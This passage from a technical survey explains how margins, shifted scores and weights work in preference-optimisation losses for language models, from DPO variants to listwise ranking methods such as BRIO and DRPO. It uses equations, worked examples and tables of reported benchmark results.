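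$$L=-\log\sigma\big(g_{\text{strong}}-\text{clip}(\bar g_{\text{weak}})\big)$$

Suppose an annotator judges that A beats C more clearly than B beats C. The score gaps between A and C and between B and C are both 0.8. Using the B–C gap as the margin for A and C raises the push to widen the A–C gap from 0.310 to 0.5.

The weaker gap $\bar g_{\text{weak}}$ comes from a slowly updated copy of the model. No gradient flows through this gap, because training could otherwise lower the loss by reversing the weaker pair. Clipping keeps the target between zero and a fixed maximum. Without clipping, the loss fluctuated and could explode.

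The results depended heavily on which comparisons were used in training. In the random version, Chittepu and colleagues drew pairs of preferences at random and trained on the stronger of each pair, so clear preferences appeared more often. In the iterative version, they matched every preference with two weaker ones, so close preferences appeared as often as clear ones. As the table above shows, the iterative version ordered 80 per cent of test pairs correctly, about eight points more than any other method, but its answers won less often than those of the random version. It got more of the close pairs right and fewer of the clear ones. Learning to tell nearly equal answers apart apparently does little to improve the answers a model writes.

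The labels in this experiment came from UltraFeedback's own ratings, so they contained no more information than the ratings did. Part of the random version's advantage may come from repeating the clear preferences. In a more realistic test, GPT-4.1-mini compared preferences drawn from a sample of 5,000. The random version then won 62.2 per cent of comparisons with DPO, while margins from ratings won 56.9 per cent. The two were close on AlpacaEval 2, scoring 11.1 and 10.4, each plus or minus about one point.

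Sun and colleagues' method, γ-PO, adjusts each pair's margin to the model's current reward gap and uses no extra labels. In their example of advice on work stress, weekend hiking (reward 0.9) and stretching during breaks (0.8) form an ambiguous pair, while hiking and drinking more alcohol (0.1) form a clear one.

For each pair, γ-PO picks the margin that minimises the logistic loss plus a penalty for deviating from equal margins. Lowering the margin always reduces the loss, but the reduction is largest where the gap is small, so pairs with a small gap get a lower margin and pairs with a wide gap get a higher one. Sun and colleagues show that this approximates a form of label smoothing that assumes each label may be wrong, with a higher probability for closer pairs.

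Adding γ-PO to SimPO raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct from 34.1 to 39.0 per cent, although the win rate without length control rose by only one point. It also raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts, from 20.7 to 22.9 per cent. The method's weakness is its reliance on the model's own scores. If the model wrongly scores a rejected answer above the preferred one, γ-PO treats the pair as probable noise and lowers the target margin, even though the model may need to learn from that pair.

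### Margins scaled by uncertainty

The strength of a preference and its certainty are different things. An annotator may strongly prefer one answer to a vague request while another annotator, who reads the request differently, strongly prefers the other. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, combine a margin from strength labels with a scale $q$ for each prompt. A larger $q$ stands for more uncertainty. Their method, UNM-DPO, has two versions, which put the following quantities inside $-\log\sigma(\cdot)$:

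$$\text{advantage-only: }\ \frac{g}{q}-m\qquad\qquad \text{whole-residual: }\ \frac{g-m}{q}$$

For A and C, with $m=1$ and an uncertain prompt ($q=2$), the advantage-only version doubles the gap needed to meet the margin, from 1 to 2. The whole-residual version keeps the required gap at 1 but makes the loss less sensitive to changes in the gap on either side of that point. The push falls from 0.550 at $q=1$ to 0.323 in the advantage-only version and 0.262 in the whole-residual version.

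Most prompts in the training data have only one pair of answers, and Khorasani and colleagues prove that one pair can't determine its prompt's scale, so they estimate the scale by pooling prompts. They split the prompts into five parts and train five auxiliary models, each on four of the parts. Each model then computes the gaps for the part it did not train on. A small network learns to predict, from features of the prompt, where these gaps fall short of their margins. The network's output stays between ½ and 2, and they freeze the network before the final training run. They don't call the result annotator noise, since it may equally reflect a hard task or errors in the auxiliary models.

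A third version, ULNM-DPO-WR, also divides each answer's log-probability ratio by the answer's length. Khorasani and colleagues compared all of these with earlier methods on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences with strength labels. The table shows win rates against DPO on 800 prompts, with a reward model as judge.

| Method | Llama-3.2-1B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Margin from strength labels | 50.6 | 54.8 |
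| ODPO | 51.4 | 52.8 |
| γ-PO added to DPO | 54.6 | 49.8 |
| SimPO | 51.2 | 58.9 |
| UNM-DPO, advantage-only | 56.9 | 53.3 |
| UNM-DPO, whole-residual | 55.9 | 55.8 |
| ULNM-DPO-WR | 61.5 | 65.3 |

The 95 per cent intervals extend about 3.5 points either way, so several of the differences between the older methods could be due to chance. Margins from strength labels did no better than DPO with the smaller model and somewhat better with the larger one. The Llama 3 experience would suggest the opposite, though these models are small and Llama 3's margin was in a reward model. γ-PO showed no consistent gain, but Khorasani and colleagues did not exhaustively retune every baseline.

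The 8B results suggest that the scale and the length correction each help little without the other. Adding the scale to the strength margin raised the win rate from 54.8 to 55.8 per cent. Adding the length correction while holding the scale constant gave 56.6 per cent, and using both gave 65.3. A likely reason is that long answers produce large log-probability ratios, so a scale fitted without the correction partly measures how much answer lengths vary. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as judge, the full method reached 21.6 per cent, its constant-scale version 17.8, DPO 16.4 and SimPO 15.3. Each of these figures comes from a single training run, and the five auxiliary models require extra compute.

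### DPO's own target

With the scores used so far, DPO has no target margin. It acquires one if we look at plain log-probabilities instead, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, point out. Write $\delta_\theta=\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ for the trained model's gap in log-probability, and $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model's. DPO's loss is then

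$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\delta_\theta-\delta_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

which is a logistic margin loss with the target $\delta_{\text{ref}}$. If we divide it by $\beta$ and let $\beta$ grow, it approaches the hinge loss $\max(0,\,\delta_{\text{ref}}-\delta_\theta)$. The target is whatever gap the reference model happened to have, and it is negative whenever that model found the rejected answer more probable.

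Suppose the reference model's log-probability for the preferred answer is 60 below that for the rejected one, which can easily happen if the preferred answer is much longer. With $\beta=0.05$, the trained model gives the preferred answer the higher probability only once DPO's gap exceeds 3. At a gap of 3, the push has dropped from 0.5 to 0.047 and the loss from 0.693 to 0.049. Training usually ends long before the gap on such a pair gets that large.

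Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) derived this threshold for the loss in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. To measure its consequences, they checked how often models give the preferred answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Most of the preference-tuned models they examined did so less than 60 per cent of the time on common datasets. Zephyr-7B-DPO scored 42 per cent on the AlpacaFarm validation set, or 54 per cent with probabilities averaged over length. Perfect optimisation would typically have given 98 or 99 per cent. They also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO. At its lowest validation loss, it had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly.

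This test is stricter than the one Chittepu and colleagues used when they found that DPO was right on 71 per cent of pairs. Their test requires only that the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's be higher than under the reference model.

Yang and colleagues want the target to be positive, so their method, Constrained Preference Optimization, adds a margin to DPO that grows as the reference model's probabilities for the two answers shrink. A variant approximately replaces the target $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ with the larger of $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ and a chosen positive number. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Constrained Preference Optimization won 32.6 per cent of comparisons on Arena-Hard, against 30.0 for SimPO, 28.9 for DPO and 22.9 for SLiC-HF, which uses a hinge loss with a constant margin. The first three methods were closer on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, where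 Constrained Preference Optimization scored 26.6, SimPO 25.9 and DPO 25.1.

They also argue, less convincingly, that a sufficiently negative target makes DPO optimise something other than the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback. DPO's derivation requires only that the difference in rewards equal $\beta(\delta-\delta_{\text{ref}})$, whatever the sign of $\delta$. Chen, Malladi and colleagues prove that perfectly optimising either objective gives the same probability ratio between the two answers. When the reference model favours the rejected answer strongly enough, both methods leave the pair in the wrong order.

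It is also unclear whether every pair should have a positive target. Even under a good model, a long, careful answer will often have a lower total probability than a short, poor one because it contains more tokens. Chen, Malladi and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the model stayed close to the reference model. As the model moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell.

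### What noisy labels do to a margin

When labels disagree, the gap that training settles on also differs from the target margin. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the plain logistic loss recovers the true preference probabilities whenever the Bradley–Terry model can represent them. If one answer wins with probability $p$, the best gap $g$ satisfies $\sigma(g)=p$, so it is zero for two answers that each win half the time.

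Now add a margin that always favours whichever answer won. The expected loss is

$$-p\,\log\sigma(g-m)-(1-p)\,\log\sigma(-g-m)$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$p\,\sigma(m-g)=(1-p)\,\sigma(m+g)$$

For $p=0.5$ the only solution is $g=0$, however large $m$ is, because the opposite effects of the two kinds of label cancel. With a hinge loss, the expected loss at $p=0.5$ is the same for every gap from $-m$ to $m$, so the data does not favour any one of these gaps over another. The table shows the best gaps for other values of $p$.

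| Share of wins | Logistic, $m=0$ | Logistic, $m=2$ | Hinge, $m=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | anything from −2 to 2 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 1.40 | 2 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 2.71 | 2 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 4.08 | 2 |

The logistic margin exaggerates small majorities. An answer that wins 60 per cent of the time gets a gap of 1.40, which without a margin would correspond to winning 80 per cent. The hinge gives every majority the full margin, so an answer that wins 51 per cent of the time ends up as far ahead as one that wins 90 per cent.

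The margin has a drawback even when two answers are exactly tied. At a gap of zero, each label pushes with a force of 0.881 at $m=2$, compared with 0.5 without a margin, so the model receives larger pushes in both directions, which cancel on average. Margins based on ratings reduce this problem if annotators rate tied answers about equally, but an accidental two-point difference in ratings gets the same margin as a real one.

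The calculation assumes that the data contains both outcomes. If a pair has only one label, only what the model learns from similar pairs can offset that label's effect. If annotators split evenly between A and B but the dataset records only one vote, for A, a constant margin of 2 raises the downward push on B from 0.5 to 0.881.

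## Ranking and margin in one objective

To use both the order of a whole list and the distances between its ratings, a trainer can give every pair its own target margin, build the margins into the scores that a listwise loss compares, or add a margin loss to a ranking loss as a separate term. For a list ordered from best to worst, the formulas are

$$L_{\text{pairs}}=\sum_{i<j}\max\big(0,\;m_{ij}-(s_i-s_j)\big)$$

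$$L_{\text{shift}}=L_{\text{rank}}(s_1-q_1,\dots,s_K-q_K)$$

$$L_{\text{sum}}=L_{\text{rank}}+\mu\,L_{\text{margin}}$$

Here $m_{ij}$ is the target margin of answer $i$ over answer $j$, $q_i$ increases with the quality of answer $i$, and $\mu$ is the weight of the margin loss.

### A margin for every pair

Margins for every pair of a list come from text summarisation and are older than DPO. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *BRIO*, found that a fine-tuned summarisation model, BART, was a poor judge of its own output. Given the best and the worst of its candidate summaries, it assigned the higher probability to the better one only 54.8 per cent of the time. They ranked the candidates for each article by ROUGE and trained the model on every pair, with a target margin proportional to the distance in rank:

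$$m_{ij}=\lambda\,(j-i)$$

The target margin between the scores of neighbouring candidates in the ranking is $\lambda$, and between the first and fourth it is $3\lambda$. A candidate's score is the summary's log-probability divided by a power of its length, with no reference model. After training, the model gave the better of two candidates the higher probability 79.6 per cent of the time.

The target can instead be proportional to the difference in quality. The table shows both targets for the four-answer example, with $\lambda=1$ for rank distance and 0.25 per rating point for quality. The shortfall is each pair's hinge loss.

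| Pair | Gap | Rank-distance target | Shortfall | Rating target | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A and C | 0.8 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| A and D | 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0 |
| B and C | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0 |
| B and D | 2.5 | 2 | 0 | 1.75 | 0 |
| C and D | 1.7 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Total | | | 2.9 | | 0.45 |

Each hinge term pushes the scores of two answers apart with a force of either 1 or 0. The net push on an answer is therefore the number of worse answers it doesn't yet lead by the required margin, minus the number of better answers that don't yet lead it by the required margin. The net pushes on A, B, C and D are +3, 0, −2 and −1 with rank-distance margins, and +2, −1, −1 and 0 with rating margins.

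The rank-distance loss reaches zero only when each answer leads the next by at least 1. It therefore requires the same minimum gap between A and B as between C and D, although A and B differ by one rating point and C and D by four. The push on B is 0 because a push down from A and a push up from C cancel out, which does not mean that the loss protects B.

The two results differ partly because the margins have different scales. Rating margins of 0.25 per point require a total spread of 2, while rank-distance margins require 3. Raising the rating margins to 0.375 per point makes the spreads equal. The pushes then become +3, +1, −2 and −2, so the loss pushes B up and pushes C and D down equally.

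The formula gives every pair equal weight, but the published code does not. Lee, Goka and Ko (2025), in *BRIDO*, built their method on BRIO's code and printed the modified loss function, which averages the losses of all pairs at the same rank distance and then adds the averages. In a list of 16, the pair of best and worst then counts as much as all 15 pairs of neighbours together. In the example with rank-distance margins, the pushes change to +1.83, 0, −0.83 and −1, and D replaces C as the answer with the strongest downward push.

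### Equal steps between unequal answers

Sul and Choi (2023), in *Balancing Lexical and Semantic Quality in Abstractive Summarization*, criticised rank-distance margins for separating candidates of equal quality. Two summaries with identical ROUGE scores still get different ranks, so the loss imposes a margin between them. In pools of 16 candidates, they found at least two different summaries with the same average ROUGE score in 46 per cent of pools on CNN/DailyMail (news articles) and 73 per cent on XSum (one-sentence summaries of BBC articles). Only the XSum figure is a majority, though they describe both that way. A pool of 16 has 120 pairs, so an exact tie may affect only one of them. Near-ties are probably the larger problem, since two candidates in adjacent ranks get the same margin even if their scores differ by only a hundredth of a point.

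BalSum makes the target margin proportional to the difference in ROUGE, so tied summaries get a margin of zero. It trains a separate model to choose among finished summaries. The fairest comparison is with SimCLS, which also trains a RoBERTa model to choose but uses margins based on rank distance. On CNN/DailyMail, BalSum scored 46.58 on ROUGE-1 and SimCLS 46.34. On XSum, where ties were most common and quality margins should therefore have helped most, BalSum scored 47.17 and SimCLS 47.37. BalSum also did better on CNN/DailyMail by BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, with 89.67 against 88.92, but this may be due to its second loss, which is aimed at meaning. Changing how the model represents documents moved ROUGE-1 by up to 1.2 points, several times BalSum's lead over SimCLS on CNN/DailyMail. The criticism of rank-based margins is sound, but this experiment is weak evidence of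 how much the margins matter.

The ablations in *BRIDO* provide a closer test. Lee and colleagues searched over several settings, including both types of margin, and their best models on both datasets used margins based on quality differences. Their method normally ranks each candidate by its similarity to the other candidates, but one variant ranks by similarity to the reference summary alone, as BRIO does. That variant differs from BRIO mainly in its margins, but also in settings such as the number of candidates. The table compares this variant with BRIO. The consistency score is GPT-4's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well a summary agreed with its article.

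| Dataset and margin | ROUGE-1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| XSum, rank distance (BRIO) | 48.86 | 3.68 |
| XSum, quality difference | 47.53 | 3.77 |
| CNN/DailyMail, rank distance (BRIO) | 47.74 | 4.45 |
| CNN/DailyMail, quality difference | 47.21 | 4.52 |

Training with quality margins gave lower ROUGE scores and slightly better consistency on both datasets. Lee and colleagues tuned their settings for consistency, while BRIO's developers tuned theirs for ROUGE, and this difference may fully explain the results.

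They also found a fault in the ratings. The reference summaries in both datasets often contain facts that the article doesn't mention, and BRIO learned to write summaries like them. On a test that checks a summary by asking questions about it, BRIO scored 65.9 on CNN/DailyMail, compared with 80.6 for the model it started from. Some of that drop occurs because the test gives higher scores to summaries that copy the article word for word. Still, a margin makes a model follow its ratings more closely, including where the ratings are wrong.

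Adams, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) provide indirect evidence on near-ties in *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?* They trained models to summarise scientific and clinical texts with rank-distance margins and varied only which four of 20 candidates they used for each text. Sets with the largest quality differences improved relevance by an average of 0.110 standard deviations, and random sets did equally well. Sets with the smallest differences improved it by only 0.067, and sets of average-quality candidates by 0.024. These results fit the idea that forcing apart the scores of nearly equal summaries is of little use, but sets with small differences also give any loss less information to learn from.

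### SLiC's comparison of four losses

Soon after BRIO, Zhao and colleagues included its loss in their comparison under the name "list rank". It improved overall ROUGE by 3.49 per cent, less than the 4.27 and 3.63 per cent of the two single-pair losses. The fourth loss has no margin. It maximises the average quality of the candidates, weighted by the model's own probabilities:

$$L_{\text{reward}}=-\sum_i q_i\,p_i,\qquad \text{push on } i=p_i\,(q_i-\bar q)$$

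where $p_i$ is candidate $i$'s share of the total probability on the list and $\bar q$ is the weighted average quality. Every answer of above-average quality rises. In the example, using the ratings as $q$ and the softmax of the scores as $p$, the average is 7.64 and the pushes are +0.54, +0.14, −0.47 and −0.22. This loss improved ROUGE by 3.47 per cent, almost the same as BRIO's.

With a hinge loss, the same sets of scores bring both the constant-margin loss and the rank-distance loss to zero. If every better answer must lead every worse one by at least $\lambda$, then each answer leads the next by at least $\lambda$, and the first leads the fourth by at least $3\lambda$. The two losses differ only in how hard they push distant pairs apart during training. In this experiment they also differed in whether each step used one random pair or the whole list, so the result does not show that lists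 are worse than pairs. Zhao and colleagues tuned the size of the margin separately for each loss.

The differences between the losses were also small compared with the effects of other choices. Starting from the fine-tuned checkpoint that predicted text best, rather than the one with the best ROUGE, raised the improvement from 3.96 to 4.93 per cent, a larger change than the 0.8 points between the best and worst of the four losses.

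These results are from 2022. Later work on chat models mostly used the simplest version, a constant margin on single pairs, as in SLiC-HF. BRIO's list margins reappeared mainly in summarisation.

### When the scores can satisfy every margin

A list of four answers has six target margins but only four scores, so it isn't obvious that the scores can satisfy all the targets at once. They can if each target is a difference between two qualities, $m_{ij}=q_i-q_j$. Setting each score to

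$$s_i=q_i+c$$

with any constant $c$ makes every gap exactly equal to its target. Rating margins have this form, and so do rank-distance margins, with $q_i=-\lambda i$. Lambert gives the example of answers rated 5 and 2, whose margin is 3. If a third answer is rated 4, its margins of 1 below the first and 2 above the second add up to the same 3.

Margins judged separately for each pair may not be additive. Suppose a judge wants A to lead B by 1, B to lead C by 1, and A to lead C by 5. Scores can meet all three requirements, but only if at least one of the smaller gaps is well above its target. If the judge also prefers C to A, no scores can meet all the requirements. In general, a set of requirements $s_i-s_j\ge m_{ij}$ has a solution unless the targets around some loop of pairs sum to more than zero. Adding the requirements around a loop cancels every score, which leaves $0\ge$ the sum of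 the targets. Language models that compare pairs one at a time sometimes produce loops with a positive sum, and the hinge loss cannot reach zero on a list with such a loop. Targets of the form $q_i-q_j$ sum to zero around any loop, so they can always be met.

There is also a link with the theory behind DPO. If the score is DPO's, $s_i=q_i+c$ is equivalent to

$$\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)\,e^{\,q_i/\beta}$$

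for the answers on the list. This is the best possible model from the derivation of DPO, with the scaled ratings as rewards. A trainer who chooses 0.25 per point is therefore choosing how much reward a rating point is worth. Rank distance amounts to declaring that each step down the ranking costs the same reward, which for A and B is clearly wrong.

### Margins as shifted scores

In a logistic loss the same algebra turns a margin into a change of scores:

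$$-\log\sigma\big(s_i-s_j-(q_i-q_j)\big)=-\log\sigma\big((s_i-q_i)-(s_j-q_j)\big)$$

The loss with margins is the ordinary loss applied to shifted scores, $\tilde s_i=s_i-q_i$. The shift subtracts more from better answers, which gives worse answers an advantage. *RainbowPO* (2024) describes the margin in ODPO as a home advantage, which here belongs to the worse answer.

Shifting also works for losses that don't compare answers in separate pairs, such as Plackett–Luce. At a shift of 0.25 per rating point, the example's shifts are 2.25, 2, 1.25 and 0.25. The shifted scores are −1.25, −1.00, −1.05 and −1.75. The table shows the pushes before and after the shift.

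| Loss | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | +0.886 | −0.114 | −0.466 | −0.306 |
| All pairs, shifted | +1.490 | +0.246 | −0.706 | −1.030 |
| Full Plackett–Luce | +0.605 | −0.048 | −0.316 | −0.240 |
| Full Plackett–Luce, shifted | +0.757 | +0.275 | −0.358 | −0.674 |
| Top-one | +0.605 | −0.395 | −0.178 | −0.032 |
| Top-one, shifted | +0.757 | −0.312 | −0.297 | −0.148 |

With the shift, the first two losses push B up instead of slightly down, and they push D down the most instead of C. The top-one loss still pushes B down the most, but only slightly more than C.

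The shifted all-pairs loss gives D a push of −1.030, even though D's gaps already meet their rating margins and the hinge loss gives it no push. This happens because a logistic loss keeps pushing after a gap reaches its target. When every gap equals its target exactly, all the shifted scores are equal, and the all-pairs loss pushes the four answers by +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. These pushes spread the scores further apart than the ratings justify.

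### DRPO's rank-dependent score

Zhou, Wang and Yu (2024), in *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking*, put the margin inside the score of a listwise loss. Their method, DRPO, gives the answer at rank $i$ the score

$$\tilde s_i=\frac{1}{|y_i|}\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)+\tau\,(i-1)-\kappa V_i$$

The first term is the average log-probability per token, and there is no reference model. The second term adds a bonus of $\tau$ for every step down the ranking, equivalent to a rank-distance margin with $\lambda=\tau$. $V_i$ is a running average of the log-probabilities of earlier answers at the same rank, and $\kappa$ ($\beta$ in the paper) sets its influence.

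The running average makes the margin move. The target for answer $i$ over answer $j$ is $\tau(j-i)+\kappa(V_i-V_j)$, so it grows as the model learns to separate the two ranks. For an answer pair with a typical gap, $V_i-V_j$ equals the gap itself, and solving for the gap gives a requirement of

$$\frac{\tau\,(j-i)}{1-\kappa}$$

when $\kappa$ is below 1. With $\kappa=0.5$, the model has to reach twice the margin that $\tau$ alone suggests.

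DRPO then sorts the answers by these scores and evaluates the order with NDCG, a measure of ranking quality developed for search engines. An answer with rating $r$, between 0 and 1, has a gain of $2^r-1$, which is divided by $\log_2(1+\text{position})$. NDCG is the sum of these discounted gains divided by the sum for the ideal order. If answers A to D are rated 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, swapping A and B in the ideal order lowers NDCG by 0.03, and swapping A and D lowers it by 0.29.

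Ordinary sorting has no useful gradient, because a small change in a score usually leaves the order unchanged. DRPO uses a sorting network, a fixed series of comparisons between neighbours, and replaces each swap with a weighted average of the two answers. The weights depend smoothly on the difference between the two answers' scores. After all the comparisons, each position holds a mixture of answers, and the loss is the negative NDCG computed from the average rating at each position.

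The network sorts the scores after the margin has shifted them. With the example's scores in place of the log-probabilities, $\tau=1$ and no running average, the four shifted scores are 1.0, 2.0, 2.2 and 1.5. The network therefore puts C first and A last, although A's unshifted score is tied for the highest. DRPO still requires equal spacing, as BRIO does, but it penalises a missing gap between A and B less because NDCG takes the ratings into account.

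Zhou and colleagues tested DRPO on lists of eight answers to prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 judged each model's answer better than the dataset's preferred answer.

| Method | Qwen1.5-0.5B | Qwen1.5-1.8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair | 28.3 | 47.6 |
| All pairs | 33.9 | 56.2 |
| Full Plackett–Luce | 35.7 | 55.1 |
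| LiPO | 35.6 | 63.0 |
| DRPO | 42.8 | 69.1 |

Removing the rank-dependent score from the smaller model lowered its win rate from 42.8 to 38.3 per cent, though the reported error ranges (±5.0 and ±3.4) overlap. The change also restored DPO's score, which brings back the reference model and drops the averaging over tokens, so the test doesn't show how much of the 4.5-point drop came from removing the margin.

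Adding the same score to other methods raised the smaller model's win rate by about 3 points with the DPO loss on a single pair and by 16 points with PiRank, another differentiable ranking loss. A margin is unlikely to help one loss five times as much as another, so PiRank probably worked badly with the scale of DPO's scores.

DRPO's lead narrowed on UltraFeedback with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. It scored 26.5 per cent on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.3 for LiPO, which weights pairs instead of giving them margins, and 15.1 for DPO. LiPO thus achieved most of DRPO's improvement over DPO without a margin.

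Most of the newer list losses don't use target margins. GraphDPO and Yamashita and colleagues' POLPO, both from 2026, avoid the problem of tied answers by leaving answers unordered where the data doesn't justify an order. The 2026 margin methods by Khorasani and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues work on one pair at a time.

### A ranking loss plus a margin loss

The top-one loss compares A with the rejected answers but doesn't order B, C and D. A margin loss among those three can supply the missing comparisons:

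$$L=-\log p_A+\mu\!\!\sum_{\substack{i<j\\ i,j\in\{B,C,D\}}}\!\!\max\big(0,\;q_i-q_j-(s_i-s_j)\big)$$

With a margin of 0.25 per rating point, the target gaps are 0.75 for B over C, 1.75 for B over D and 1 for C over D. The current gaps of 0.8, 2.5 and 1.7 already exceed these targets, so at first the margin term contributes nothing and the gradient comes from the top-one loss alone.

It doesn't stay idle, because B falls faster than C. To follow what happens, suppose that each score moves freely in proportion to its push. Under the top-one loss, a rejected answer's score falls at the rate $p_j=e^{s_j}/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of all the exponentials. The quantity $e^{-s_j}$ then grows at the rate

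$$\frac{d}{dt}\,e^{-s_j}=e^{-s_j}\,p_j=\frac{1}{Z}$$

which is the same for every rejected answer. Adding the same growing amount to each $e^{-s_j}$ eventually swamps the differences they started with. Left to itself, the top-one loss drives B, C and D towards the same score, as if they were equally bad.

The margin term takes effect when B's score has fallen to 0.91 and C's to 0.16, a gap of 0.75. From then on, whenever the gap narrows further, the term pushes B by $+\mu$ and C by $-\mu$, and the two scores fall together. The table compares the scores when A's has reached 2.70.

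| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | −1.50 |
| Top-one loss alone | 2.70 | 0.00 | −0.37 | −1.63 |
| With rating margins | 2.70 | 0.19 | −0.56 | −1.63 |

The margin keeps B's score higher and C's lower than they would otherwise be. Without it, B's lead over C shrinks from 0.80 to 0.37, but with it, the lead stops shrinking at 0.75. A little later, the gap between C and D reaches its own target of 1, and from then on the scores of all three rejected answers fall together, with the gaps between them unchanged.

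Any weight $\mu$ above about 0.1 is enough to hold the gap between B and C. When the margin term becomes active, the top-one loss pushes B down 0.19 harder than C, and the hinge counters this by pushing the two in opposite directions. If the gap is too small at the start, a larger $\mu$ restores it faster.

Shifting the scores inside the top-one loss has a similar effect without a second term. The same derivation applies to the shifted scores, so $s_B-q_B$, $s_C-q_C$ and $s_D-q_D$ converge. The answers end up spaced according to their ratings, with B 0.75 above C and C 1 above D. In the example, B's lead over C shrinks gradually from 0.80 towards 0.75 and never drops below it. The sum has the advantage of directly correcting a gap that is too small, while the shifted loss corrects it only as a by-product of pushing the rejected answers away from A. In a real model the scores don't move freely,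 so the shifted loss's correction could be weak.

### Published relatives of the sum

The objectives closest to this sum come from outside chat training. BalSum adds a softmax loss to its rating margins. The softmax compares each of an article's candidate summaries with summaries from other articles, while the margins order the candidates among themselves. Unlike in the example, the margins act within the good group instead of the bad one. On ROUGE-1, the measure that the margins already used, Sul and Choi got 46.58 on CNN/DailyMail with both losses and 46.64 with the margin loss alone, so adding the softmax loss did not improve the score.

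The loss function in Lee and colleagues' paper also has an optional term that fits the description. This term requires the reference summary to score higher than every candidate, with a separate weight and margin, while the main term ranks the candidates. The reference corresponds to A and the candidates to B, C and D. The paper's main comparisons don't vary the optional term, so its contribution is unknown.

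*DimPO*, from September 2026, is the most recent example and includes a direct ablation, but it ranks the tokens that a model attends to, not answers. Although it does without separate training pairs, its listwise term is still a weighted sum over all pairs in a list, with the same margin for each. The second term is a cross-entropy loss on the 64 tokens with the most attention:

$$L_{\text{DimPO}}=L_{\text{list}}+\lambda L_{\text{head}}$$

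The aim is to compress the attention vectors of a trained model without changing what it attends to. When the vectors were cut from 128 dimensions to 64, adding the second term reduced the divergence from the original attention from 0.74 to 0.57, and the error in the attention layer's output from 0.005 to 0.002. It helped at every size down to a single dimension. The second term specifies how much attention each of the top tokens should receive, which a ranking with a constant margin can't do. This gives a reason to expect that two terms in a sum help each other when they carry different information, though BalSum's result suggests that they don't when the information is the same.

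There is also some evidence against ordering the rejected answers. *MPPO* (2024) concludes from its experiments that promoting a single best answer and suppressing the others is more effective than ranking them. If that holds for a dataset, the margin among B, C and D adds little.

### What keeps the scores from sinking together

The margins, the shifted losses and the sum depend only on differences between scores, as the plain ranking losses do, so none of them fixes the overall level of the scores. A's score always rises in the calculation above only because the scores there move independently. In a real model, A's probability can fall along with those of the other answers while every margin stays satisfied.

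A model trained with BRIO's pairwise loss alone could rank summaries but could no longer write them. BRIO therefore adds this loss, with a weight $\gamma$, to the usual cross-entropy loss, which directly rewards a high probability for the reference summary. ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail rose from 44.3 without the pairwise loss to 46.0 at $\gamma=1$ and 47.8 at $\gamma=100$, then fell to 46.8 at $\gamma=1000$. The best weight, 100, is less extreme than it looks because cross-entropy in the paper's formula is summed over tokens, while the pairwise loss uses a log-probability divided by a power of the length. For a summary of 50 tokens and a power of 1, $\gamma=100$ gives each unmet margin only twice the weight of the cross-entropy on each token.

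Zhao and colleagues found such an anchor less important. When they removed it, about 85 per cent of their improvement remained, and their models still wrote good summaries. They started from a fine-tuned model and trained on one pair at a time, so the model may have moved less from its starting point. *SLIME* (2026) combines margins with an anchor on the preferred answer and a penalty for very low token probabilities in the rejected one.

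## Weighting rejected answers by quality or difficulty

A margin sets how far apart two scores should be. The main alternative, used in LiPO, is to weight each comparison so that a pair of very unequal answers affects the model more than a near-tie. A trainer can also specify what share of the probability each answer on the list should have.

Weights and margins lead to different gaps when labels disagree. Suppose one answer wins with probability $p$, and the pair has weight $w$ whichever answer wins. The expected loss is

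$$w\big[-p\log\sigma(g)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-g)\big]$$

The weight $w$ multiplies a pair's whole loss, so the best gap still satisfies $\sigma(g)=p$. A weight therefore doesn't exaggerate small majorities as a margin does. Weights matter because all the answers share the model's parameters, and when the model can't fit every pair, the weights determine which pairs it fits best.

### Weights from the ratings

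PRO, short for Preference Ranking Optimization, builds rating differences into the Plackett–Luce loss. Song and colleagues, who introduced it, divide each score by a temperature that falls as the difference in quality grows. This is the same as multiplying the score by the difference. At choice $k$, the probabilities are

$$p^{(k)}_i=\frac{e^{d_{ki}s_i}}{\sum_{j\ge k}e^{d_{kj}s_j}},\qquad d_{ki}=q_k-q_i\ \ (i>k),\qquad d_{kk}=\max_{i>k}d_{ki}$$

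and the push on a losing answer is $-d_{ki}\,p^{(k)}_i$. If we halve the ratings in the four-answer example, the differences from A are 0.5 for B, 2 for C and 4 for D. With all scores at zero, the first choice pushes the three by −0.125, −0.5 and −1, so the worst answer gets eight times the push on the near-best one.

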